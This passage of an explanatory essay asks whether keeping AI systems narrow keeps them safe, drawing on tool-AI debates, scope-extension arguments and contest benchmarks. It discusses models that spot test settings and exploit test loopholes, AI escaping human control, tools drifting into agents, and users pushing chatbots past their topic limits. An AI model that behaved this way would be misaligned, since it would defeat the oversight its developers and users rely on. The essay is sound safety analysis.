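# Does keeping AI systems narrow keep them safe over time?

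## What counts as a narrow AI system, and how narrowness is used as a safety argument

Narrow AI does one job or a few closely related jobs, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI, by contrast, can write, translate, program and answer questions across many subjects. Some people propose avoiding dangerous AI by building only narrow systems. They reason that if every system does a single useful thing, nobody will build one that could do something terrible. The strength of this argument depends heavily on what "narrow" means, and people use the word for several different properties.

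The chess engine Stockfish takes a board position and returns a move, and it plays better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Amazon's shopping assistant, renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, answers customers' questions about products, recommends things to buy and tracks parcels. A person using any of the three would probably call it narrow. But Stockfish can only play chess, while the shopping assistant runs partly on the same kind of language model that people use to write software.

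### Four meanings of "narrow"

*Narrow capability* means that the model itself cannot do much outside one field. Stockfish is a clear example. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade AI systems separately on performance, which compares a system with skilled people at a task, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They give Stockfish and AlphaFold the top performance grade, above every human, but class both as narrow. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) similarly describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. At least in board games, then, a system can outperform every human without being general.

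AlphaFold is hard to classify. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, lists it as narrow, and defines narrow AI partly by a lack of ability to transfer what it has learned to new tasks. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models. Models trained to predict protein structure also help to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them, and to design certain ring-shaped peptides. Both classifications are defensible, since AlphaFold cannot write an email but can do much more within molecular biology than predict how proteins fold. Its range within biology is what matters to someone worried about biological harm.

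*Narrow use* means setting up a model with wider abilities to do only one job. The model is usually a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, on which companies build many separate products. A retailer can instruct the model to discuss only shopping, or add a filter that blocks other topics. It can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Fine-tuning makes a model better at the chosen job, but experiments are needed to show whether it removes any of the model's other abilities.

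Amazon's assistant is narrow in this sense, though it has always had broad capabilities. Amazon says that software routes each customer's question to one of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom model based on the store's data. The limits on such products can be weak. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that users got both Chipotle's bot and Amazon's assistant to answer unrelated requests, such as coding questions.

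*Narrow authority* means that the system may take only a few kinds of action, whatever it is able to do. Stockfish returns a move and AlphaFold returns a predicted structure, and a person decides what happens next. A very broad language model can have equally narrow authority if it can only put text on a screen. The shopping assistant has gained broader authority. It can put items in a customer's basket for review, and for members of Amazon's Prime scheme it can also complete the purchase. The customer names a price, and the assistant keeps checking for up to six months. If the price falls far enough, it buys the item with the customer's default card and address, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes the company as leaning into "agentic" tools. The question of authority becomes pressing with *agents*, which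 are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps to reach a goal.

*Intended purpose* is the job that the maker states on paper. Medical device regulators, for example, assess it. Of the four properties, it has the loosest connection to what the machine does. Stockfish has narrow capability and narrow authority, yet it works perfectly for a chess player who consults it on a phone during a tournament, a use its makers never intended. Conversely, "helping customers shop" described the shopping assistant just as well after it could spend their money as before.

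### The argument in three premises

People who offer narrowness as a reason to think a system safe seldom spell the argument out. In full it runs like this:

1. A given harm needs some ability or power.
2. This system lacks that ability or power.
3. The system will go on lacking it, through updates, reuse, new users and combination with other systems.

If all three hold, the system will not cause that harm. The argument deals with one harm at a time, so it can succeed for one harm and fail for another for the same system. For example, Stockfish cannot help anyone make a poison, but it can help someone cheat at chess, because that needs only the ability Stockfish has.

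There is also a tension between premises 1 and 2. Suppose the harm is an AI system escaping human control. If someone claims that this requires broad knowledge, long-range planning and skill at deceiving people, they can easily show that most systems lack the full set, but premise 1 is open to attack because a system could perhaps do the damage with less. If they list only the bare minimum, premise 1 is safe but premise 2 is much harder to defend. A narrowness argument is most useful against harms that really do require breadth. It is of very little use against a wrong diagnosis, which a purely medical system can produce without knowledge of other fields.

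The senses of "narrow" differ in how well they support premise 2. Narrow capability supports it directly, since the system lacks the ability. With narrow use, the system has the ability but instructions or a filter block it, so premise 2 is true of the whole product only while they keep working. Narrow authority helps with harms that require the system to act, such as moving money, but does much less about harms that reach people through what they read, such as dangerous advice. Intended purpose alone doesn't support premise 2, because it is only a plan for how the system will be used.

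A prominent use of the argument comes from Microsoft, where Mustafa Suleyman announced a new "superintelligence" team under his own leadership. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, begins from an admission: he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. His alternative is a series of very strong systems that each keep to one domain, with limits on their autonomy. He writes that these pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges", alignment being the problem of getting a system to act as people intend. (Proposals for "tool AI", meaning AI that informs or assists a person and does not pursue goals on its own, rest on similar ground.)

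Suleyman's example is MAI-DxO, a medical diagnosis system built as a coordinating layer on top of general models like OpenAI's o3. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced it, tested it on cases where a separate language model held the patient's file and revealed the findings piece by piece. Working alone, o3 got 78.6% of the diagnoses right at an estimated medical cost of $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184. It also raised the accuracy of ready-made models from several companies by 11 percentage points on average.

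So most of the diagnostic skill was already in the general model, along with its other abilities. MAI-DxO is narrow in use, but nothing described in the paper limits its capabilities to medicine. Suleyman calls it a "directional example", and a later medical system might be built differently. But for a system like this one, premise 2 has to rest on the coordinating layer and the limits to autonomy rather than on a lack of wider ability.

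An engineer would want to see the argument inside a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The standard can be demanding. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter that favours tool AI, says that any guarantee about an autonomous system should give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Suleyman's essay gives no such probability. The chapter also compares tool AI to a chainsaw and concedes that being a tool does not make a system inherently safe.

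### Premise 3 and the passage of time

Premise 2 describes a system when it is examined, while premise 3 covers all the time afterward that the system, or something made from it, is in use. A test at release can support premise 2 but cannot establish premise 3 alone, because the system in use later may differ from the one tested.

The general risk is *scope extension*, which means giving a system tasks, surroundings or powers beyond those for which its makers designed and checked it. This most commonly happens through updates. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers keep fine-tuning models after release and connect them to outside databases, so that capabilities accumulate with each update without a repeat of the original training. The owner of a product like MAI-DxO can also swap in a newer general model without changing the product's stated task. Scope can also extend through reuse,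 as when a structure predictor is used to design peptides, and through new users, who make requests that the makers did not foresee.

Combination is the hardest of these to check, because every part can pass its own test. Keep The Future Human recommends building composite systems in which no single component comes close to general intelligence and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. The chapter presents this as a safety feature because people could monitor how the parts work together. That may be right, but showing that each component is narrow is weak evidence about the assembled system, which would need its own safety case.

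Even a small risk from each update adds up over many updates. Suppose each update independently has a 1% chance of giving the system the missing ability or power. The probability that the system still lacks it after *n* updates is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 updates. Fifty is a realistic number, since Amazon says it has made more than 50 technical upgrades and additions to its shopping assistant since launch. The 1% is invented, and nobody has measured the true rate. The risk is also much lower if the maker repeats the full check after every change, since each check can catch an unwanted addition before customers get it.

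A system's surroundings also change, even when its software stays the same. Its *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which its makers designed and tested it, such as certain roads, speeds and weather for a driverless car, or certain targets for a weapon. Stockfish has an enormous operating domain, every legal chess position, but the rules of chess ensure that it never faces anything else. The shopping assistant has to handle whatever a customer types. Bengio and colleagues call such settings open-ended domains, in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

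The release test has a weakness, even as evidence for premise 2, when a product runs on a foundation model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This problem doesn't arise with a chess engine, which is one practical reason to care whether a product is narrow in capability or only in use.

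### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can show whether the premises are compatible, for instance whether a system strong enough to be worth building could really lack the ability in question. They can also identify pressures that would lead an owner to widen a system, but they cannot establish how often owners give in. Comparisons of specialised and general systems on the same task measure what an owner gives up by staying narrow. These comparisons bear on premise 3 because an owner has a motive to replace the narrow system, and may do so before long, if the general one does the job better or does it as well for less money.

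Controlled experiments bear most directly on premise 2. Researchers can build a model without a certain skill, or block its use of that skill, and then try hard to elicit it. If they succeed, premise 2 is false for that model, but failure shows only that those particular attempts did not work. Researchers can also retrain the model and test it again, which simulates part of premise 3, though over days or weeks rather than the years a product is in use. They can test premise 1 separately by checking whether a system confined to a single field can already do serious damage there.

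Observing released products shows what owners and users do outside a study. The cases that reach the public are the visible and embarrassing ones, so they can prove that something happens but not how often. Regulators' records are more systematic because they cover every product that had to go through the process. However, they contain the intended purpose that makers declared and the changes they reported, which may differ from what customers do with the product.

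Military and industrial case reports provide the most detailed evidence on premise 3. Investigators often reconstruct years of decisions, including when an organisation gave a working system a new mission or setting, and who rechecked it. Many of the machines involved contain no AI, so the reports are better evidence of how organisations extend the use of a trusted system than of how a model's abilities grow. Investigators also tend to write them after a failure, so extensions that went smoothly are much less well documented.

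## Theoretical arguments: can a system be both powerful and narrow, and will it stay so?

Theorists have argued since at least 2012 over whether a very capable AI system can stay limited in what it does. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would not recommend the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute expected someone to build a machine far more intelligent than people that would maximise a *utility function*, a formula that scores possible outcomes. It hoped to find a formula that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the formula, because nobody could test the plan before everything depended on it.

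### The case for limited systems

Karnofsky's alternative was a tool that works something like Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver can take, adjust or ignore. On his account, a tool and an agent differ in one line of their instructions. Both calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports A to the user, with its likely consequences and some other actions that score well. If programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it, they can leave out the second step, even in a machine that is better than people at everything.

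This is a proposal for narrow authority that places no limit on capability. Like other forms of narrow authority, it supports premise 2 (the system lacks the ability or power) only for harms that require the machine itself to act.

Karnofsky also expected the tool's authority to grow. At first, a tool that needed more data could only recommend collecting it. Its owners could later skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. This is ordinary engineering practice, but it extends the tool's scope. To keep relying on premise 3 (the system will go on lacking the ability or power), someone would have to check the tool again each time a review step was dropped. Karnofsky thought tools would be the default because practically all software already ran that way, and because intelligence seemed to him to involve listing and scoring actions before taking any.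 He was not highly confident of the second point.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the clearest case for narrow *capability*. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text. He argued that optimising a system harder for a bounded task makes it less dangerous, contrary to what many people assume. Spare ability uses computing time and money, so optimising for one job removes it. An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, just as a car built for racing cannot carry a load of passengers. Drexler's conditions were that the task be limited in space, time and scope, and that the measure of success penalise both resource use and any effects outside the task.

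If those conditions held everywhere, competition alone would secure premise 2. It would also support premise 3, since each new version would be more specialised than the last. But this depends on how much spare ability costs, and the evidence since 2019 is mixed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that large language models have made it relatively trivial to develop a translation application. A developer who does this gets the model's other abilities at no extra charge, because thousands of products share the cost of training it. By contrast, *Keep The Future Human* describes a trend towards smaller, specialised models that companies *distil* from large ones by training the small model to imitate the large one. Companies do this because large models are expensive to run, which is much what we would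 expect from Drexler's argument.

Drexler did not require his AI services to have narrow knowledge, either. He thought an excellent translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering, and that good optimisation would apply all of it to translating. That may well be right for the translator as delivered. It is less reassuring for premise 3, because someone who later retrains the translator for another job starts with a system that already knows a lot of chemistry.

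Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) combines limits on authority with limits on capability. He distinguishes autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and sees the danger of losing control in systems that are high in all three. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A small language model is general but not very intelligent, and AlphaGo is extremely competent at a single game. He expects systems with two of the properties to be more useful and riskier than these, and to need a lot of management.

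This is mainly a claim about premise 1 (the harm needs some ability or power), and it covers one harm, the loss of human control. Aguirre's own discussion of chemical weapons shows that another harm can have fewer requirements. At present a malicious person would have to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. A capable and obedient tool could replace the team without any autonomy.

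Keep The Future Human also concedes, in a footnote, that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. It suggests limiting such a system's ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Another footnote says that small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but that the reliability needed for a safety-critical job takes extensive knowledge of the real world. The demand for fewer crashes could therefore push a carmaker towards a broader system, which is a problem for equating narrow with safe.

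### What combining narrow parts does to premise 2

Drexler and Aguirre both ultimately want general ability, which they would get by connecting limited parts. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in his "comprehensive AI services" means the same as the "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and his collection of services includes developing new ones.

Premise 2 can be true of each part of a system and false of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example, although they use it to make a different point. An attacker trying to trick an employee of a large company can scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, write each of them a persuasive email and then exploit the accounts of those who respond. Most of these steps look innocent in isolation, and a model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud. The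 harmful ability lies in the attacker's code that joins the steps together, so the fraud would work even if someone had correctly certified that neither the email writer nor the profile scanner could run it.

Testing every combination of services isn't feasible. Twenty services make 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more (2²⁰ − 21). Nearly all of those would be pointless or harmless, so the raw count overstates the danger. The safety case for the assembled system only has to cover the arrangement of services in use, including the software that coordinates them.

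Drexler notes that engineers can restrict what information reaches each part, and a part cannot pass on information it never had. They can also test parts separately and have independent systems check one another's work, which is harder when everything happens inside one opaque machine. These advantages are greatest when the connections between parts are fixed, and an owner can then assess the assembly as a single system. But if the assembly is general by design, premise 2 is false for any harm that needs generality, and the safety case has to rest on limits to what the assembly is allowed to do.

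Premise 3 is weaker. A collection that can produce new services has no fixed set of abilities to assess, so somebody would have to approve each new service and consider what it adds to the existing ones. Drexler acknowledges this. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that a full range of services would include building dangerous agents on request, and that people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it. He also leaves open how to stop interactions among services from producing agent-like behaviour. He expects developers to routinely run into bad interactions and learn from them, which is plausible for small failures but much less reassuring for rare large ones.

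### Whether a powerful planner can be only a tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute under review, replied to Karnofsky's proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He began with the calculating step, which Karnofsky had sketched as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check all possible routes. A real planner searches selectively, so its answer depends on the search method as well as on the goal. He counted four components that the sketch left unexplained: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without trying them all, and one that explains the result.

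He used Rubik's Cube to show how much the planning component might have to contain. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. This took original mathematics and new software. A planner that outdid them would also have to do original research and write its own code, so a machine built to plan well would be able to program even if nobody had asked for that ability.

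This counts against premise 2 for open-ended planners, but it has little bearing on the programs they design. The program that solves the cube in 20 moves is as narrow as software can be, although finding its method took breadth. Drexler's separation of development from application relies on this difference between finding a method and using it, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on whether owners deploy the planner itself or only what it has designed.

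Yudkowsky then turned to the reporting step, on which the safety of a tool depends. A true account of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will yield a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user is accepting the machine's answers on faith. Calculating and executing are still nominally separate, but in practice the user is carrying out the machine's plans.

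How serious this problem is depends on how easily people can check an answer. A laboratory can make a small amount of the protein and study it before anyone takes it as a drug, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Advice about how to run a government is harder to check, because often the only real test is to follow it. Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might be the right approach, but he argued that it needed the same specialists and the same hard thinking as an agent, and that calling it a tool made it sound easier than it was.

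Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* identifies one solid advantage of tools. Suppose the top-scoring plan is to kill people one after another. An agent could start doing so, but a tool's users would grow suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and score badly. However, the plans that survive this filter are those that nobody will stop once they are under way, either because people like them or because people notice the trouble too late. The users also judge each plan from the tool's own summary of it, so a badly designed standard for summaries could be as harmful as a badly designed goal. Armstrong rated the tool "slightly safer" than a free agent.

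A later post of his, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), adds a short argument:

1. The user asks for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources that the user controls.
2. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing the user owns.
3. The best plans use the best resources heavily.
4. So for a great many goals, the top plan will involve letting the AI act.

The "want" in the title is a figure of speech, since the argument requires only that the system rank plans, not that it desire freedom. Besides "turn me into an agent", the plan could be to copy the software into some other design, or it could be one that works best if the users keep coming back for more advice and always follow it.

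Commenters objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would do so, and that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that even if the tool stops after making a suggestion, the suggestion itself can be the problem. He added that the real question was how far a toy example applies to real systems, and that answering it would be a much longer project.

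Narrow capability would help at step 2. Stockfish can output only chess moves, which can't express a proposal to give it control of a company. AlphaFold's outputs are similarly confined to structures. The argument applies to systems whose possible answers include plans about the wider world, and a chatbot built on a general language model can produce such plans even when its instructions limit it to one subject. The argument is therefore an objection to relying on narrow authority when the system's capability is broad, and it mostly doesn't apply to systems with narrow capability.

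### Whether skill in one field stays in that field

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* argues that people cannot indefinitely get medical breakthroughs from an AI that knows only medicine. It describes the facts of medicine as "shadows cast by a larger world". Some medical problems benefit from general intelligence, so a developer who keeps making a system better at medicine will eventually make it smarter in general, and it will begin to infer things about that larger world.

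Drexler thought that such inference makes the boundary of a system's knowledge less sharp, but only within limits. For example, nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from physics that contains no language. MIRI could accept that example, because its claim concerns a system that people push without limit, whereas Drexler had in mind services with bounded tasks and resources. Both could be right, in which case the practical question is whether systems can do useful medical work while staying within the safe range.

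MIRI, which is pessimistic about AI in general, concedes that a developer could possibly push a narrower science AI further before the first warning signs appeared, perhaps as far as cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing. It suggests first having a weak AI read medical papers and rewrite the facts in a special-purpose language, because ordinary papers mention the outside world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. The developer would then train a new system on those facts alone.

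The note also ranks fields by risk: programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory would all make a system dangerous sooner than medicine would. On this view, each additional thing the system has to know makes it less safe, but some kinds of knowledge add more risk than others. Premise 2 is therefore a matter of degree, and the choice of field affects how long it holds.

The conditions are strict, though. MIRI imagines a single international project, with all other frontier development banned, no time pressure, and a commitment to stop at the first warning sign rather than patch the system until the sign goes away. Its benchmark for warning signs is behaviour that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus already showed routinely in 2024. Even under these conditions, MIRI calls the project extremely dangerous, says it would trust only a handful of people to run it, and recommends not trying.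 A commercial medical product built on a general model meets none of these conditions, and the general model has already learned programming and psychology.

Nobody can settle by reasoning how quickly skill in one field brings skill in others. AlphaFold is evidence that a narrow system can make a lot of progress on some problems. But predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is a well-defined task with plenty of data, so it may be a poor guide to whether a narrow system could plan a course of treatment or invent a new kind of drug. Michaud has studied the question on a small scale by trying to build models with only the wanted skills.

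### Whether owners will leave a narrow system alone

The arguments so far concern what designers could build, but Premise 3 also depends on what owners do afterwards. The strongest theoretical argument against it is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. He argues that agents will outcompete tools in the market and learn better than them.

The market argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a decision takes two minutes, one for the machine and one for the person who checks its work. However fast the machine becomes, the process can't run more than twice as fast, because the person still takes a minute. The incentive to remove the person grows as the machine improves. At the start, removing the person would double the speed. Once the machine is ten times faster, a decision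 takes 66 seconds, 60 of them for the person's check, and removing the person would make the process eleven times faster.

The demand for quality can have the same effect. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He also cites YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to a method based on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The product's purpose was still to recommend videos, so a description of that purpose would have revealed little about the change.

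His argument about learning is that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The agent should often be better, because it can also choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then surpassed every human by playing against itself.

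AlphaGo's actions, however, were moves on a simulated board, and after training it still had no power over anything except a game of Go. A developer can let a system act freely in training and then give the finished product almost no authority. The learning argument therefore shows that agency may be useful in *making* a powerful system, not that the system must have authority in the world. The logical point also holds only if, as Gwern states, the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. And it compares only performance, so an agent could perform better and still be the less safe choice.

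The market argument is more convincing, but its strength varies by industry. For example, a one-second delay is ruinous in high-frequency trading but doesn't matter for most medical diagnoses. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Measured performance gaps and an economic model from the research organisation RAND give some idea of how large that pressure is.

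Developers' plans fit his prediction. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in 2025, and attributes this to demand from users and investors. It also argues that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more agent-like, whatever their makers intend. These companies were selling general models, so their plans are better evidence that general tools become agents than that narrow ones, such as a protein predictor, would.

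Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can remain a tool, but they agree that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They argue that other controls are available. Owners can audit a system before and during use, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They can also apply *least privilege*, a computer security rule that gives each part of a system only the access its task requires. In nuclear reactor control, for example, tightly scoped automatic tools handle what has to happen fast, while people keep overall control.

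On the three premises, they hold that catastrophe requires power, that capability alone does not confer power, and that institutions can withhold it. They expect institutions to have time for this because adoption in high-stakes work is slow. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars went through more than twenty years of gradually widening tests. They also see a commercial reward for caution, since Waymo, which has a strong reputation for safety, outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit.

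These empirical claims are better supported in some industries than in others. The authors give social media as a counterexample, because competition made feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow, and harm was hard to trace to any one product. They leave out military AI. They describe an "ever-present temptation" to remove human bottlenecks and let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, though they expect the resulting errors to discourage it.

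One of their reassurances can even work against premise 3. Before a system gets power over important decisions, they say, it will have to prove itself in less critical settings. That would weed out systems that fail early and obviously. But this is also how scope extension happens. A good record in one setting becomes the reason for moving a system into another, where the record may no longer apply. Slow adoption gives people time to check each move, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

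The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described why organisations skip such checks in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), though he was writing about ferries, chemical plants and nuclear power rather than AI. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both pressures move the organisation towards the accident boundary unless something counters them.

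This drift can happen without anyone being reckless. Each adjustment makes sense to the person making it, who usually cannot see what colleagues elsewhere have adjusted. Backup protections make the drift harder to notice, because when one fails the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen proposed making the boundary explicit and visible to the people working near it, rather than only urging them to be careful.

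The limits within which engineers have tested an AI product are a similar boundary. A customer asks for one more function, or a manager saves a salary by dropping a review step, and the product works just as well the next day. Rasmussen's model explains how a system could leave its tested scope without anyone deciding that it should. But he built the model from industries in which accidents had drawn attention, so it cannot show that most organisations drift, and it does not estimate how fast drift happens.

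### An illustration: a 10% chance each year

Suppose that an owner has a 10% chance each year of making an *unassessed extension*, meaning that the system gets some new task, setting or power without a new safety assessment. The figure is invented. Suppose also that the years are independent, so that getting through one year without an extension makes the next neither safer nor riskier. The chance of at least one unassessed extension in ten years is then

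1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349 ≈ 65%.

This is the chance that the original safety case no longer describes the system in use. It differs from the chance of an accident, since many extensions would do no harm. A yearly risk that most managers would tolerate makes such a mismatch more likely than not within seven years.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the ten-year figure could be lower or higher. Owners differ. If half of them never make an unassessed extension and the other half have a 20% chance each year, the first-year average is still 10%, but the ten-year figure for the whole group falls to 45%. Drift of the kind Rasmussen described would raise the figure, because people become less careful as years pass without incident.

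| Assumption | Chance of at least one unassessed extension in ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% every year, independent | 65% |
| Half of owners at 0%, half at 20% a year | 45% |
| 10% in the first year, then two percentage points more each year | 88% |
| 10% yearly chance of an extension, with nine in ten assessed before use | 10% |

Reassessment changes the result more than any of these adjustments. If the owner assesses nine out of ten extensions before they go into use, the yearly chance of an unassessed one drops from 10% to 1%, and the ten-year chance drops to about 10%. If the owner assesses every one, both drop to zero. The assessments also have to be good. Suppose the owner assesses nine out of ten extensions, every extension has a serious problem, and each assessment has a 10% chance of missing it. The yearly chance that an extension gets through, either unassessed or wrongly approved,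 is then 0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 1.9%, or about 17% over ten years.

Reassessment does not keep the system narrow, since under the same assumptions the system still has a 65% chance of gaining some new task, setting or power within the decade. The difference is that somebody has assessed the change first. The safety case would then rest on the habit of reassessing, and narrowness would help mainly by making each assessment smaller and easier. The habit also depends on people recognising that they are extending the system, which is difficult when they do so through a series of small changes made for convenience.

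## Comparisons of specialised and general systems on the same tasks

The competitive pressure that Gwern described depends on how much an owner loses by keeping a system narrow. Researchers can measure part of that loss by giving a specialised system and a general one the same task. Programming contests work well for this comparison because a computer marks every entry by running it.

### Programming contests

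The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives secondary-school students six hard problems, worth 600 points in total, and accepts up to 50 programs per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI systems on the 2024 problems. The first, o1-ioi, is the general reasoning model o1 with further training on programming and a strategy that engineers designed for this contest. It divided each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It then ran them on 256 test inputs of its own, grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups first. Competing live under the contestants' rules, o1-ioi scored 213, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

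The second system was o3, o1's general successor, which used none of the engineers' hand-built methods. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal line of about 360. In training, o3 had learned to do some of what the engineers had built by hand. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second, simpler but slower program and compared the two programs' outputs.

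OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, and these show where each improvement came from:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with further training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2214 |
| o3, with no hand-made strategy | 2724 |

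Specialising o1 raised its score by 541 points, and o3 scored another 510 points higher. The comparison is uneven because o3 had more training and OpenAI ran it on the olympiad problems after the contest was over. A version of o3 with its own contest strategy might have scored higher still. The result shows how quickly a specialised system can lose its advantage, but not that a general system beats a specialised one of the same age. OpenAI built the specialised system for a 2024 contest, and by February 2025 a general model had made it unnecessary.

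Specialising still helps when the underlying model stays the same. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems. They generated, grouped and ranked programs, using a method similar to o1-ioi's.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models on worked solutions to contest problems from a collection of 22,000 (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). Their larger model, Ultra-CC, attempted the 2026 olympiad while the contest was running and used the scores of its earlier submissions to improve later ones. It scored 535.4, against 498.27 for the best human contestant.

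This is an impressive result for a specialised system, but general models contributed at every stage. Ultra-CC began as NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra and was trained on worked solutions from another general model, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 still scored higher than Ultra-CC on single attempts at the 2025 problems (66.0% against 59.4%). Ultra-CC's contest score also depended on the rounds of feedback and on as many as 760 processors, so the score does not show how GLM-5.2 would have done with the same help.

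The team's smaller model, Nano-CC, is a better argument for staying specialised. It uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, compared with 55 billion for Nemotron-3-Ultra. Yet it scored 48.5% on the 2025 olympiad, against Nemotron-3-Ultra's 45.5%, and was only slightly behind on two other sets of contest problems. An owner who handles millions of similar requests could save a lot of money with such a model. This is close to what Drexler predicted about the cost of unused ability, although Nano-CC too started out as a general model and may have kept its other skills.

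### From olympiad mathematics to research

In mathematics, a general system overtook specialised ones within a year. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) introduced one system for formal proofs and another for geometry. According to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), the two systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and the systems then needed two to three days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini worked from the problems in ordinary language and scored 35, enough for a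 gold medal, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

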